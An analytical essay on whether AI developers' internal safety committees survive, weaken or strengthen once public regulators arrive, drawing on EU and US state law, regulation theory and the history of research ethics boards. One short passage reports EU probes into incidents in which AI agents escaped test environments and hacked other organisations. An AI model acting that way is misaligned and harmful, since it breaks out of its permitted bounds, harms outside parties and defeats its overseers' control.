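# Do AI companies' internal safety committees survive the creation of a public regulator?

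## Internal safety committees, public regulators and what survival means

An internal safety committee is a standing body within a company that reviews its decisions about safety. Some committees include managers, while others include directors or ordinary employees. Several developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) set up such committees before the European Union or any American state had rules in force for these models. Rules and public regulators have since followed. A public regulator is a government body with legal power to demand information from companies, set or enforce rules, and impose penalties.

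Public regulators now do part of the job of the older internal safety committees. A company might close its committee as redundant, or keep it only for appearances. Managers who used to ignore the committee might also start to listen once ignoring its advice could lead to a fine. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions and some knowledge of who the regulators are.

### The bodies inside the companies

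OpenAI has both a staff group and a board committee. The staff group, called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), draws its members from different parts of the company. It evaluates how risky a model is and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The leaders can overrule the SAG. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

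A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates a task. OpenAI announced one, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in May 2024, and said in early 2025 that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. The SSC is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave the SSC explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

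Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and became a publicly traded company in November 2026, has a less familiar arrangement called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, control the other three seats. Trustees do not review models, so they can influence a release only through the directors they pick, and it is uncertain whether they can do even that. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for release decisions to go to the board. The Trust is not strictly a safety committee, but it matters here because a board committee can be only as independent as the directors available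 to sit on it.

Two further kinds are better known from other industries. An internal audit team is a group of employees who check whether the rest of the company follows its own procedures. Ideally, they report to the directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. Banks have had such teams for decades. Auditors mostly check whether the last release followed the rules, and somebody else decides about the next one. AI law is giving them more to check. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for AI company staff from the model-testing organisation METR.

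The last kind is a committee chosen by employees, modelled on the workplace health and safety committees to which workers in many countries elect representatives. Its appeal is that members owe their seats to colleagues rather than to the chief executive. OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety bodies includes neither an elected committee nor an internal audit team, though it was written for a summit and isn't a full organisation chart.

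OpenAI's employees have shown that they can exert power without a committee, though not always in support of oversight. In November 2023 the board, whose job was to oversee the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. California's law protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel, but these rights belong to individuals and do not create a body that meets, reads test results and votes.

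### Industry bodies

An industry body oversees many companies, and those companies or their profession set it up. The closest example in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced in July 2023 and which Meta and Amazon later joined. OpenAI's description says the Forum publishes technical best practices and helped create a $10 million fund for safety research, but does not mention any power to discipline members.

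Whether in-company committees survive the creation of a regulator is a separate question from whether industry bodies do, although people often discuss both as "self-regulation". An industry body that writes common standards for a whole sector already does a regulator's job, so it is an obvious candidate for takeover when a legislature creates a regulator. Members of a committee inside a company can see an unreleased model and object before anyone has made the decision, which is much harder for a regulator to do. To match that, a government would have to place its own people inside the company. In other industries, the two kinds of body have often had different outcomes, so a state takeover of an industry body is weak evidence about what will happen to a committee like the SSC.

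### Which regulators exist

A regulator can legally compel companies to act, unlike a government body that merely takes an interest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, describes agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, test frontier models before release. Companies signed these agreements voluntarily and can presumably withdraw, so CAISI is a tester rather than a regulator. A tester can give an internal safety committee findings, but only a regulator gives its members a penalty to cite when a manager wants to press ahead.

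By that standard, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the strongest regulator of frontier AI in Europe or the United States. The EU's AI Act covers any company that deploys a model in the EU after training it with at least 10^25 computing operations, unless the Office grants a waiver. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

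Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, over incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

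In the United States, individual states regulate AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and all three put heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The states' arrangements for administering these laws differ considerably.

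California has spread the work over several offices, so the definition of a regulator fits the state as a whole better than any one of them. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and large developers also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. The Government Operations Agency will keep a register of private AI auditors under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that no developer has to hire one, although an audit may reduce its legal liability. Days later, Newsom ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing state-credentialed auditors on site at AI companies, which would bring outsiders close to the work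 that internal committees now do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the register, explained the reason for it in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework."

New York comes closer to the conventional model. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a dedicated office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* places inside the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write rules as well as apply them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and, from that date, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new research centre at Binghamton University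 will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the state's law, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require independent audits.

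| Jurisdiction | Start date | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Stan |
| California | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Kodama and Chen; The Paypers |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The Paypers |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027; compulsory audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Latham & Watkins |

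The federal government has no comparable standing body to collect reports and enforce safety rules. States were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is also voluntary. The federal government can still issue occasional orders under its general trade powers. In June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as CSIS records.

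The list may change in 2027. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

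The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, California's law is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. No company has been under an AI regulator for long, so most of the evidence on how regulators affect internal committees has to come from other industries.

### Five outcomes

The creation of a public regulator can have one of five outcomes for an internal safety committee. The company may abolish the committee, with nobody taking over its work. The regulator may absorb it, taking over its task and often its staff or rules. The committee may be marginalised, meaning that it still exists but no longer affects decisions. It may be unchanged, keeping the authority, information and people it had before. Or it may be strengthened, gaining authority, information, independence or resources because of the regulator.

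The hard part of that last definition is "because of". Companies reorganise for many reasons, such as a stock market listing or a change of chief executive, so a committee may gain or lose power in the same year as a new law without any connection between the two. The SSC's power to halt releases is hard to classify. California's attorney general was involved, but he was dealing with the restructuring of a non-profit, and the state's frontier AI law was not yet in force. This was government pressure, but it is doubtful whether it counts as the effect of an AI regulator.

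A committee with several tasks may also fare differently in each. For example, it could lose incident investigations to a state office but receive better information about upcoming releases in the same year. Classifying each task separately then makes more sense than giving the whole committee a single label.

### Four tests

An organisation chart looks the same whether a committee is marginalised, unchanged or strengthened. Four questions help to tell them apart.

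A charter, a list of members and a record of recent meetings show whether the committee exists. This is usually the only one of the four questions that an outsider can answer with confidence.

Whether a committee can stop a decision depends on who has the last word when it says no. On paper, the SSC can stop a release and the SAG cannot. Stokel-Walker rightly distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it. A committee that has never used its veto may never have had cause to, or its members may not dare, and outsiders can't tell which. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told him that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires companies to publish so little.

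Committee members need test results in enough detail to check them, and early enough for an objection to make a difference. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, offers a rough benchmark for timing. Kodama and Chen report that it recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days of access to a model before release. The recommendation covers evaluators, not committees, but a committee that first sees the results on the eve of a launch has too little time to review them.

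An internal safety committee without its own staff has to rely on the people it is supposed to check. Members also have a reason to agree with a chief executive who can replace them at will.

All four questions need to be asked twice, once before the regulator arrives and again some time after. Without the earlier answers, it is easy to blame the regulator for a weakness the committee already had. The SAG, for example, has only ever had an advisory role, so it has no veto for a new law to take away.

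Tarn is an invented AI developer whose release committee has five senior employees and meets every fortnight. Tarn releases a model only if a majority of the committee votes for it. The committee has two full-time analysts who read the raw test logs, and only the board can remove a committee member. Then a state passes a law that requires Tarn to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within three days.

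Tarn's lawyers set up a compliance department to handle the filings, and the two analysts move there because they know the material best. The lawyers also worry that the state might one day ask to read minutes recording a refusal that management later overruled, so they change "approve" to "advise" in the committee's charter. Instead of the logs, the committee now gets twelve slides from the product team two days before each launch. One member keeps asking for the logs, and the chief executive, who now appoints the members, replaces her.

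Tarn's committee still meets every fortnight and has its own page in the published framework, so its existence is better documented than before. But it can no longer stop a release, it does not see the facts in time or in full, and it has no staff and no members in a position to object. It was marginalised rather than absorbed, because the analysts moved to the compliance department and not to the state. Nobody does the committee's old job any more, since state officials read Tarn's filings but never see a model before its release. A researcher who had only the published framework would count the committee as a survivor, and might well record it as strengthened.

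## What theories of regulation predict

Researchers disagree about why companies police themselves, so they also disagree about how a regulator would affect a committee like OpenAI's SSC. A company that set up its committee to avoid regulation has little reason to keep funding it once a regulator exists. But if the committee's main problem was that managers could ignore it, a regulator might fix that. Sociologists are more pessimistic and expect the committee to survive because officials accept its existence as proof of good conduct, whether or not it does anything. Most of this work concerns pollution, medicines, stockbroking or employment, so applying it to AI requires some care.

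### Self-policing to keep the government out

Pre-emptive self-regulation is self-policing that a company adopts to make government rules less likely or less strict. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers would gain from tighter pollution rules, but they have to organise and lobby to get them, which is expensive.

Companies can exploit that expense. In an invented example, a law would be worth $50 million to consumers and the campaign for it would cost $20 million, so the campaign is worth running. If the companies voluntarily clean up until the law would add only $15 million more in benefits, the campaign is no longer worth running. The companies deter their political opponents by making them better off, whereas an established firm normally deters competitors by making entry look unprofitable. Maxwell and colleagues, who used membership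 of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership rose.

A safety committee fits this model quite well. It costs money, and executives can point to it when legislators ask whether a law is necessary. After the law passes, the committee can no longer help discourage a campaign for it. The company will then cut the committee's budget or close it unless the committee can justify its cost in some other way.

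That forecast goes beyond the model, which explains why companies restrain themselves before a law passes, not what they dismantle afterward. There is also a selection effect. Where self-policing prevents regulation, no regulator is created, so the committees that exist when a regulator arrives come from industries where self-policing failed to prevent one. Those committees may already have been weak, and if many of them close, that weakness might be more to blame than the regulators.

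Passing one law also doesn't end the threat of more. DIGIT can add to New York's rules and Congress may yet pass its own law, so AI companies still have reason to impress officials. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary cuts in pollution, including avoiding future liability, heading off boycotts and encouraging tighter standards that raise competitors' costs. They also list fewer inspections, a motive that applies only once a regulator can inspect. If a regulator goes easier on companies with working committees, its arrival gives companies a reason to keep them. The forecast of decline is therefore most convincing where the law looks final and officials treat good and bad committees alike.

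### Watchdogs with the state behind them

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite started from the practical problem that no government can afford enough inspectors. He drew on a research programme that had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. The parent company sent three inspectors for more than a week, twice a year, without warning, for a total of at least thirty inspector-days a year.

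Company inspectors could also do things no official could. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were dismissing low test results as errors and recording the product as full strength. He began slipping under-strength samples into the queue to see who would report them.

But a company that can catch wrongdoing may not want to, and Braithwaite expected companies left to themselves to ignore most recommendations that would cost them money in the long run. His remedy was enforced self-regulation, in which the law requires a company to police itself and the state checks that it does. Each company writes its own rules, and an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors make some spot checks but spend most of their time auditing the group. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

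The most important provision for an internal committee is the duty to report. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The group's routine reports stay confidential, so a company that follows the group's advice keeps its information private. Managers who overrule the group risk an investigation, bad publicity and prosecution by someone who has the group's internal warnings.

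For example, Braithwaite thought such a duty might have prevented Allied Chemical's illegal discharges of the pesticide Kepone into the James River. Kepone earned the company $600,000 a year in profit, and the discharges cost it almost $30 million. Top management had learned of the violations late, and Braithwaite had little doubt that a compliance group threatening to report them would have got them fixed.

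A committee might gain authority even from a regulator that rarely fines anyone. Braithwaite cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that the heads of large organisations often can't get their own orders obeyed. Companies struggle to make workers wear safety helmets, for instance, and do best when they can say that the government insists. A committee member arguing for a delayed launch could tell an impatient product team the same thing.

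Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about whether the compliance group could be independent, and he admitted that nobody could guarantee it. Even if managers lost control of the group's promotions and budget, they could still refuse its travel requests, give it bad offices and reshuffle its staff. But he replied that he had seen tough compliance groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit before safety. He thought chief executives were a bit like politicians and could not risk antagonising every part of the company at once.

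This evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from the drug industry, where a defective batch hurts the company's customers and then the company. Managers there therefore have their own reasons to want a strict compliance group, though they did not always like having one. A production manager in Guatemala called the auditors from headquarters "a pain in the ass" when Braithwaite asked him whether he and they were on the same team.

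It is also harder to say when managers have overruled an AI safety committee. Braithwaite's compliance group compares conduct with written rules, so it has something definite to report when it finds a violation. An AI committee may have to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and it may object to a launch that breaks no rule. A duty to report only violations would keep that objection inside the company. A duty to report every rejected objection might lead managers to give way too easily, a risk Braithwaite recognised, or lead members to raise their doubts informally and leave them out of the minutes.

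### Laws that make companies plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) places enforced self-regulation in a wider group of laws that make companies study their own hazards and plan how to control them. Other laws tell companies what equipment or methods to use, or what results to achieve. Management-based regulation suits industries where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule, and where officials can't easily measure the results. Chemical safety is one of the article's examples, because serious accidents are too rare to serve as an ongoing measure of safety.

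Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Catastrophic accidents are a poor measure for the same reason, and a rule about particular safeguards could be out of date within a year. California's requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework is the same kind of rule.

A regulator that relies on a company's own analysis needs someone inside the company to do it, which ought to help an internal committee. Coglianese and Lazer also repeat a 1992 argument by Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres that managers are more likely to find rules reasonable, and so to follow them, when their own organisation wrote them.

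However, one of Coglianese and Lazer's numerical examples shows how a regulator can discourage a company from looking for hazards. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of discovering, through a study of its processes, a change that would save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, which will go ahead if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a change that helps only the public, and suppose that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes:

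0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company would now refuse to do the study even if it were free. By the same reasoning, if officials act on every hazard a safety committee finds, the company has a motive to run a committee that finds fewer.

Coglianese and Lazer concluded that regulators usually have to require companies to study their hazards as well as make improvements, and have to see enough of the study to judge it. Many agencies lack the expertise to do so. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but they could check only whether a plant was following its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

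Giving officials more access to a committee's work can also make the committee less candid. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units. According to Braithwaite, the industry objected that a unit would be less frank with managers if it knew that officials, and through them consumer groups, would read its reports. The FDA responded by agreeing not to ask for the units' findings in routine inspections. Under Braithwaite's own scheme, a compromise between secrecy and full access, the agency hears only about overruled advice. This would protect candour, but the agency would not find out about a committee that never looks hard enough to give unwelcome advice.

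Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought that management-based strategies in general could do some good, but not reliably enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

### The threat of a tougher overseer

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models industry bodies, such as the New York Stock Exchange, that police their own members under government oversight. In the model, the body decides how likely it is to investigate a member for fraud and what penalties to impose. A body that serves its members chooses laxer enforcement than customers would like, because members benefit from cheating, or at least from being free to cheat.

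Government oversight makes lax self-regulation riskier for an industry body, because the government may open its own investigations. The body then has reason to raise its standards just enough that the government sees no need to intervene. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* predicts that self-policing can give an industry's members the market power of a monopoly, but that government oversight can largely offset this power, even if the government is the less efficient overseer. The paper's experimental results matched this prediction.

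In this model, companies police themselves to keep the government from stepping in, as Maxwell and colleagues supposed, but they do it more strictly because a regulator exists. The effect depends on the regulator being able to impose something worse than self-policing. The result applies only loosely to a committee inside one company, which cannot fine anyone and answers to some of the people it checks. Still, a chief executive who expects a lax committee to bring in government inspectors has a similar reason to make it stricter.

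### Committees kept for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them. An organisation may keep such a structure for show while the work goes on without it, which is called decoupling. Decoupling is especially tempting when outsiders find it hard to judge the work itself, as with a school or a hospital, and look for visible signs of good management instead.

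Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended this idea to American laws against discrimination at work. The laws were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel specialists promoted as the way to comply. Judges and agencies gradually came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which they were judged.

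If AI regulation goes the same way, companies will set up more committees, but those committees will have less influence. Tarn's committee, which has its own page in the company's safety framework but no power to stop a release, is a typical product of this process. AI has the conditions for it because nobody has settled what an adequate safety review looks like. Coglianese and Lazer noticed a similar temptation in other industries, where a company may treat planning as "a paper exercise" to avoid carrying out an effective but expensive plan.

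Decoupling is hard to test when companies publish so little. An outsider can interpret almost any committee as being for show, even a busy one with long minutes, because the activity might only make the show more convincing.

People appointed for appearances also sometimes act independently. Braithwaite found that compliance staff in the drug industry generally won prestige and promotion by finding and correcting problems, and that chief executives had difficulty controlling a group with enough momentum. A company that hires able safety researchers to impress a regulator may find that they expect it to listen to them.

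### When a company keeps a committee that it could close

The forecasts of decline and strengthening can both be right, depending on how much a company fears the regulator. As an illustration, suppose that a company compares the yearly benefits and costs of a committee that no law requires. It keeps the committee if:

p·h·(A + r·F) + W ≥ c

Here h is the chance that a serious hazard arises in a given year, and p is the chance that the committee catches it in time. An accident would cost the company A. The regulator would punish the accident with probability r, and the penalty would be F. W is the committee's yearly value in warding off regulation, and c is what the committee costs to run. The formula assumes that managers act on the committee's warnings, so it probably overstates the committee's value.

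Let p be 0.5 and h be 0.1, so that the committee prevents an accident about once every twenty years. Let A be $100 million, W $8 million and c $10 million. Before there is a regulator, r is zero, and the committee is worth $5 million in avoided accidents plus $8 million in political protection. The $13 million total exceeds the committee's $10 million cost, so the company keeps it.

When the regulator is created, W falls to zero. If the regulator is weak, with a 20% chance of imposing a $100 million penalty, the benefit is 0.05 × ($100 million + $20 million), or $6 million, so the company closes the committee. If the regulator is strong, with a 50% chance of imposing a $400 million penalty, the benefit is 0.05 × ($100 million + $200 million), or $15 million, and the company keeps the committee.

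With these figures, the expected penalty, r·F, has to reach $100 million before the committee pays for itself. A regulator that could fine the company only $100 million would have to punish every accident. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, even certain punishment for a single violation would add only $50,000 a year to the committee's value. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so a one-in-six chance of paying it would be enough. The comparison is rough because these laws punish breaches of legal duties, not accidents as such.

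The result also depends on W falling to zero. If half of it remained, because the company still feared a stricter law or wanted fewer inspections, the committee would break even under the weak regulator. The formula omits the possibility that the regulator forces the company to fix whatever the committee finds, which would make the committee less attractive.

A legal mandate can stop the company from closing the committee, but it doesn't determine how good the committee will be. Suppose the company could replace its $10 million committee with a token one that costs $1 million and catches only 5% of hazards. The table shows the yearly benefit of each committee minus its cost. The first row assumes that outsiders can't tell the two committees apart, so both are worth $8 million in warding off regulation.

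| Situation | Full committee | Token committee |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | +$3 million | +$7.5 million |
| Weak regulator | −$4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Strong regulator | +$5 million | +$0.5 million |

Under the weak regulator, the company would rather have no committee. If the law requires one, the company will choose the token version and lose $400,000 a year instead of $4 million. An official who can check only that the committee exists will record full compliance. The full committee is the better choice only under the strong regulator, because of the expected penalty, whether or not the law requires a committee. A mandate could achieve more if officials could measure p, but they would have to test what the committee can catch, much as the quality manager did with his under-strength samples.

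The first row also suggests that a committee may be token before any regulator exists, because a company that wants only political protection will do the minimum needed to get it.

### When two overseers rely on each other

Having both a strong regulator and a serious safety committee may not improve oversight. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because each guard may be less vigilant if they believe somebody else is watching. A safety committee and a regulator could likewise each rely on the other to catch problems.

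An overseer who catches 80% of hazards misses 20%. If a second overseer is just as good and works independently, a hazard gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5), more than one diligent overseer would miss alone.

Two overseers do worse than one only if they slacken considerably. If both put in equal effort, the pair still does better as long as each catches more than about 55% of hazards. If the committee's catch rate falls to 50% while the regulator's stays at 80%, together they miss 10%, half of what the committee used to miss alone.

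The benefit can disappear even if nobody slackens, because the regulator's checks may not be independent of the committee's. If the regulator sees only what the committee sends it, it will tend to miss whatever the committee missed, and the combined figure could stay close to 20%. An AI regulator that reads companies' summaries and runs no tests of its own would be in roughly that position.

Drug industry executives told Braithwaite that they relied on the regulator. An Australian executive said that if his company fudged a research result, it was up to the health department to find out: "It's not our responsibility. That's their job." An American executive said that when colleagues could not agree on whether a drug was safe, they sometimes asked the FDA to decide. These two interview remarks show that such reliance happens, but not how often.

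A new overseer can also weaken existing discipline even when nobody is being lazy. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) modelled customers who can punish a badly performing agent through his reputation or pay for an investigation. An investigation costs more but punishes only those it finds to have cheated. When the agents set up an industry body to investigate, its investigations can displace the reputational penalties and leave customers worse off. A regulator might have a similar effect on an AI company if directors or journalists took the regulator's silence about a model as a sign that the safety committee's doubts were overblown.

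How much a committee relies on the regulator probably depends on what the regulator does. The FDA has to approve a drug before a company can sell it, so divided executives can leave the decision to the agency. California's AI law provides for no such approval, so a company there can't ask the state to settle an argument about whether a model is safe to release. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, and a committee might be more tempted to relax after the Office evaluates a model and finds no problems.

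## Research ethics boards and biosafety committees after federal rules

Two kinds of safety committee in American science have worked under federal rules for about half a century. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it begins, and an institutional biosafety committee does a similar job for genetic engineering. Both still exist in large numbers, but it is unclear how much power they have.

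The institutional review board (IRB) is a better case than the biosafety committee for studying whether internal committees survive regulation. It grew out of a hospital committee formed thirteen years before the first general federal requirement. Most biosafety committees exist because a federal agency told institutions to create them, so they offer little evidence of how such committees worked before federal rules.

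### How a hospital committee became a legal requirement

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, opened a research hospital called the Clinical Center in 1953. *Clinical Bioethics at NIH* reports that researchers had traditionally decided for themselves when to begin a study and whom to recruit. At the new hospital, a Clinical Research Committee reviewed all studies of healthy volunteers in advance. Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* traces today's research ethics boards to this committee, on which NIH researchers judged their colleagues' proposals.

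The committee had no authority outside the hospital, although NIH was paying for more and more research elsewhere. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) describes a 1963 case in which a respected cancer researcher used NIH money to inject cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. He was satisfied that the procedure was safe and thought the word "cancer" would upset the patients, so he didn't explain the experiment or ask for their consent.

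In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, extended the Clinical Center's approach to everyone with a research grant from the Public Health Service, NIH's parent body. Investigators could receive the money only if their "institutional associates" reviewed the work first, and these reviewers might be close colleagues. This was the first federal requirement for review boards outside the government.

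The boards got a firmer legal basis because of a scandal over the Public Health Service's own research. In July 1972 the press revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the service had observed untreated syphilis in 399 Black men for forty years. Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a national board to review every federally funded medical experiment on people. This national board would have come close to absorbing the local ones.

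Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which oversaw NIH, feared that Congress would give oversight of research on human subjects to a new agency outside the department, so they rushed out formal regulations on 30 May 1974. A few weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking the department's research money to have review boards and left the department in charge of the rules. In this case a government department, rather than a company, regulated itself to pre-empt outside control, and local committees gained authority as a result.

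### What the rules changed

The most important change concerned the veto. Under the 1974 regulations, nobody could start department-funded research that put people at risk until the institution had reviewed and approved it. But the Act referred only to boards that "review" research. When officials redrafted the regulations in 1979, the department's deputy general counsel, Peter Hamilton, suggested requiring only review, not approval. If the department had adopted his suggestion, IRBs would have become advisory bodies, similar to OpenAI's SAG.

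The federal regulations of January 1981 let university officials reject a study that the ethics board has approved, but not approve one that the board has refused. Few internal committees in any industry have such clear protection. A dean who wants the grant money can delay, complain or replace the board's members, but cannot override its refusal.

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the federal rules for these boards. A board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including one from outside the institution, but the outside member does not have to be present when the board votes. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board must have enough staff to support its reviews, follow written procedures and keep minutes.

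Two federal agencies inspect research ethics boards. The FDA covers research on products it regulates, whoever pays for it. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. The FDA is a full public regulator, while OHRP relies mostly on the threat that an institution could lose federal money.

In 1991 other federal agencies adopted a shared version of the HHS rules, known as the Common Rule, and twenty departments and agencies now follow some version of it. The change also gave the boards more work. The 1981 regulations had exempted most interviews and surveys, but Schrag shows that an interagency committee narrowed the exemption in 1991 by deleting 28 words about sensitive topics and adding "or reputation" to the list of possible harms. In 1995 federal officials advised that researchers should not decide for themselves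 whether their work was exempt. Schrag found no sign that anyone had investigated whether social science was harming its subjects enough to justify these changes. The boards' wider jurisdiction is not evidence that they had become better at preventing harm.

### From volunteers to compliance offices

For decades, faculty volunteers ran the typical research ethics board with the help of a single clerk, according to Babb's *Regulating Human Research*. They often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. Babb, a sociologist who had served on her own university's board, calls this the era of "approximate compliance".

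Around the late 1990s, a new round of research scandals led federal officials to discipline several prominent institutions. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer named Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended most of the university's federally funded research on human subjects. Other universities could see that a badly run board might get their own research suspended.

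Research institutions hired staff to run their institutional review boards (IRBs). By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of IRB professionals worked in offices with at least three full-time staff. Many of the new employees had postgraduate degrees and reported to senior administrators rather than to the faculty chair. In another survey that year, the median cost of running an IRB at an academic medical centre was $781,224 a year.

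The staff also took over many of the decisions. They now often decide whether a study is exempt and tell researchers what to change before the board sees a proposal. Experienced staff can also approve lower-risk studies themselves. Staff reviewed Babb's application to do the research for her book, and the full board never met to discuss it. Faculty still make up most of a typical board and debate the riskiest studies.

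This partly improves the committees' performance on the fourth test, which concerns staff and independence. Professional reviewers have more time to read long trial protocols than volunteers who also teach. But they work for the institution whose research they check, and a university hires them largely to protect its grants.

### The boards that took the work away

Local IRBs kept their veto, but a growing share of studies now bypasses them. Federal rules helped create their competitors, independent boards that belong to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research. In 1981 the FDA extended compulsory review to studies outside institutions, such as trials run by doctors in private practice. These doctors had no hospital or university board, and independent boards grew up partly to serve them.

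Drug companies then began to pay for far more trials, and they wanted quick decisions. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about eighteen weeks. GAO spoke to only eleven boards and warned that they were not a representative sample, but other evidence also suggested that independent boards were faster. Independent boards also meet more often and pay their members.

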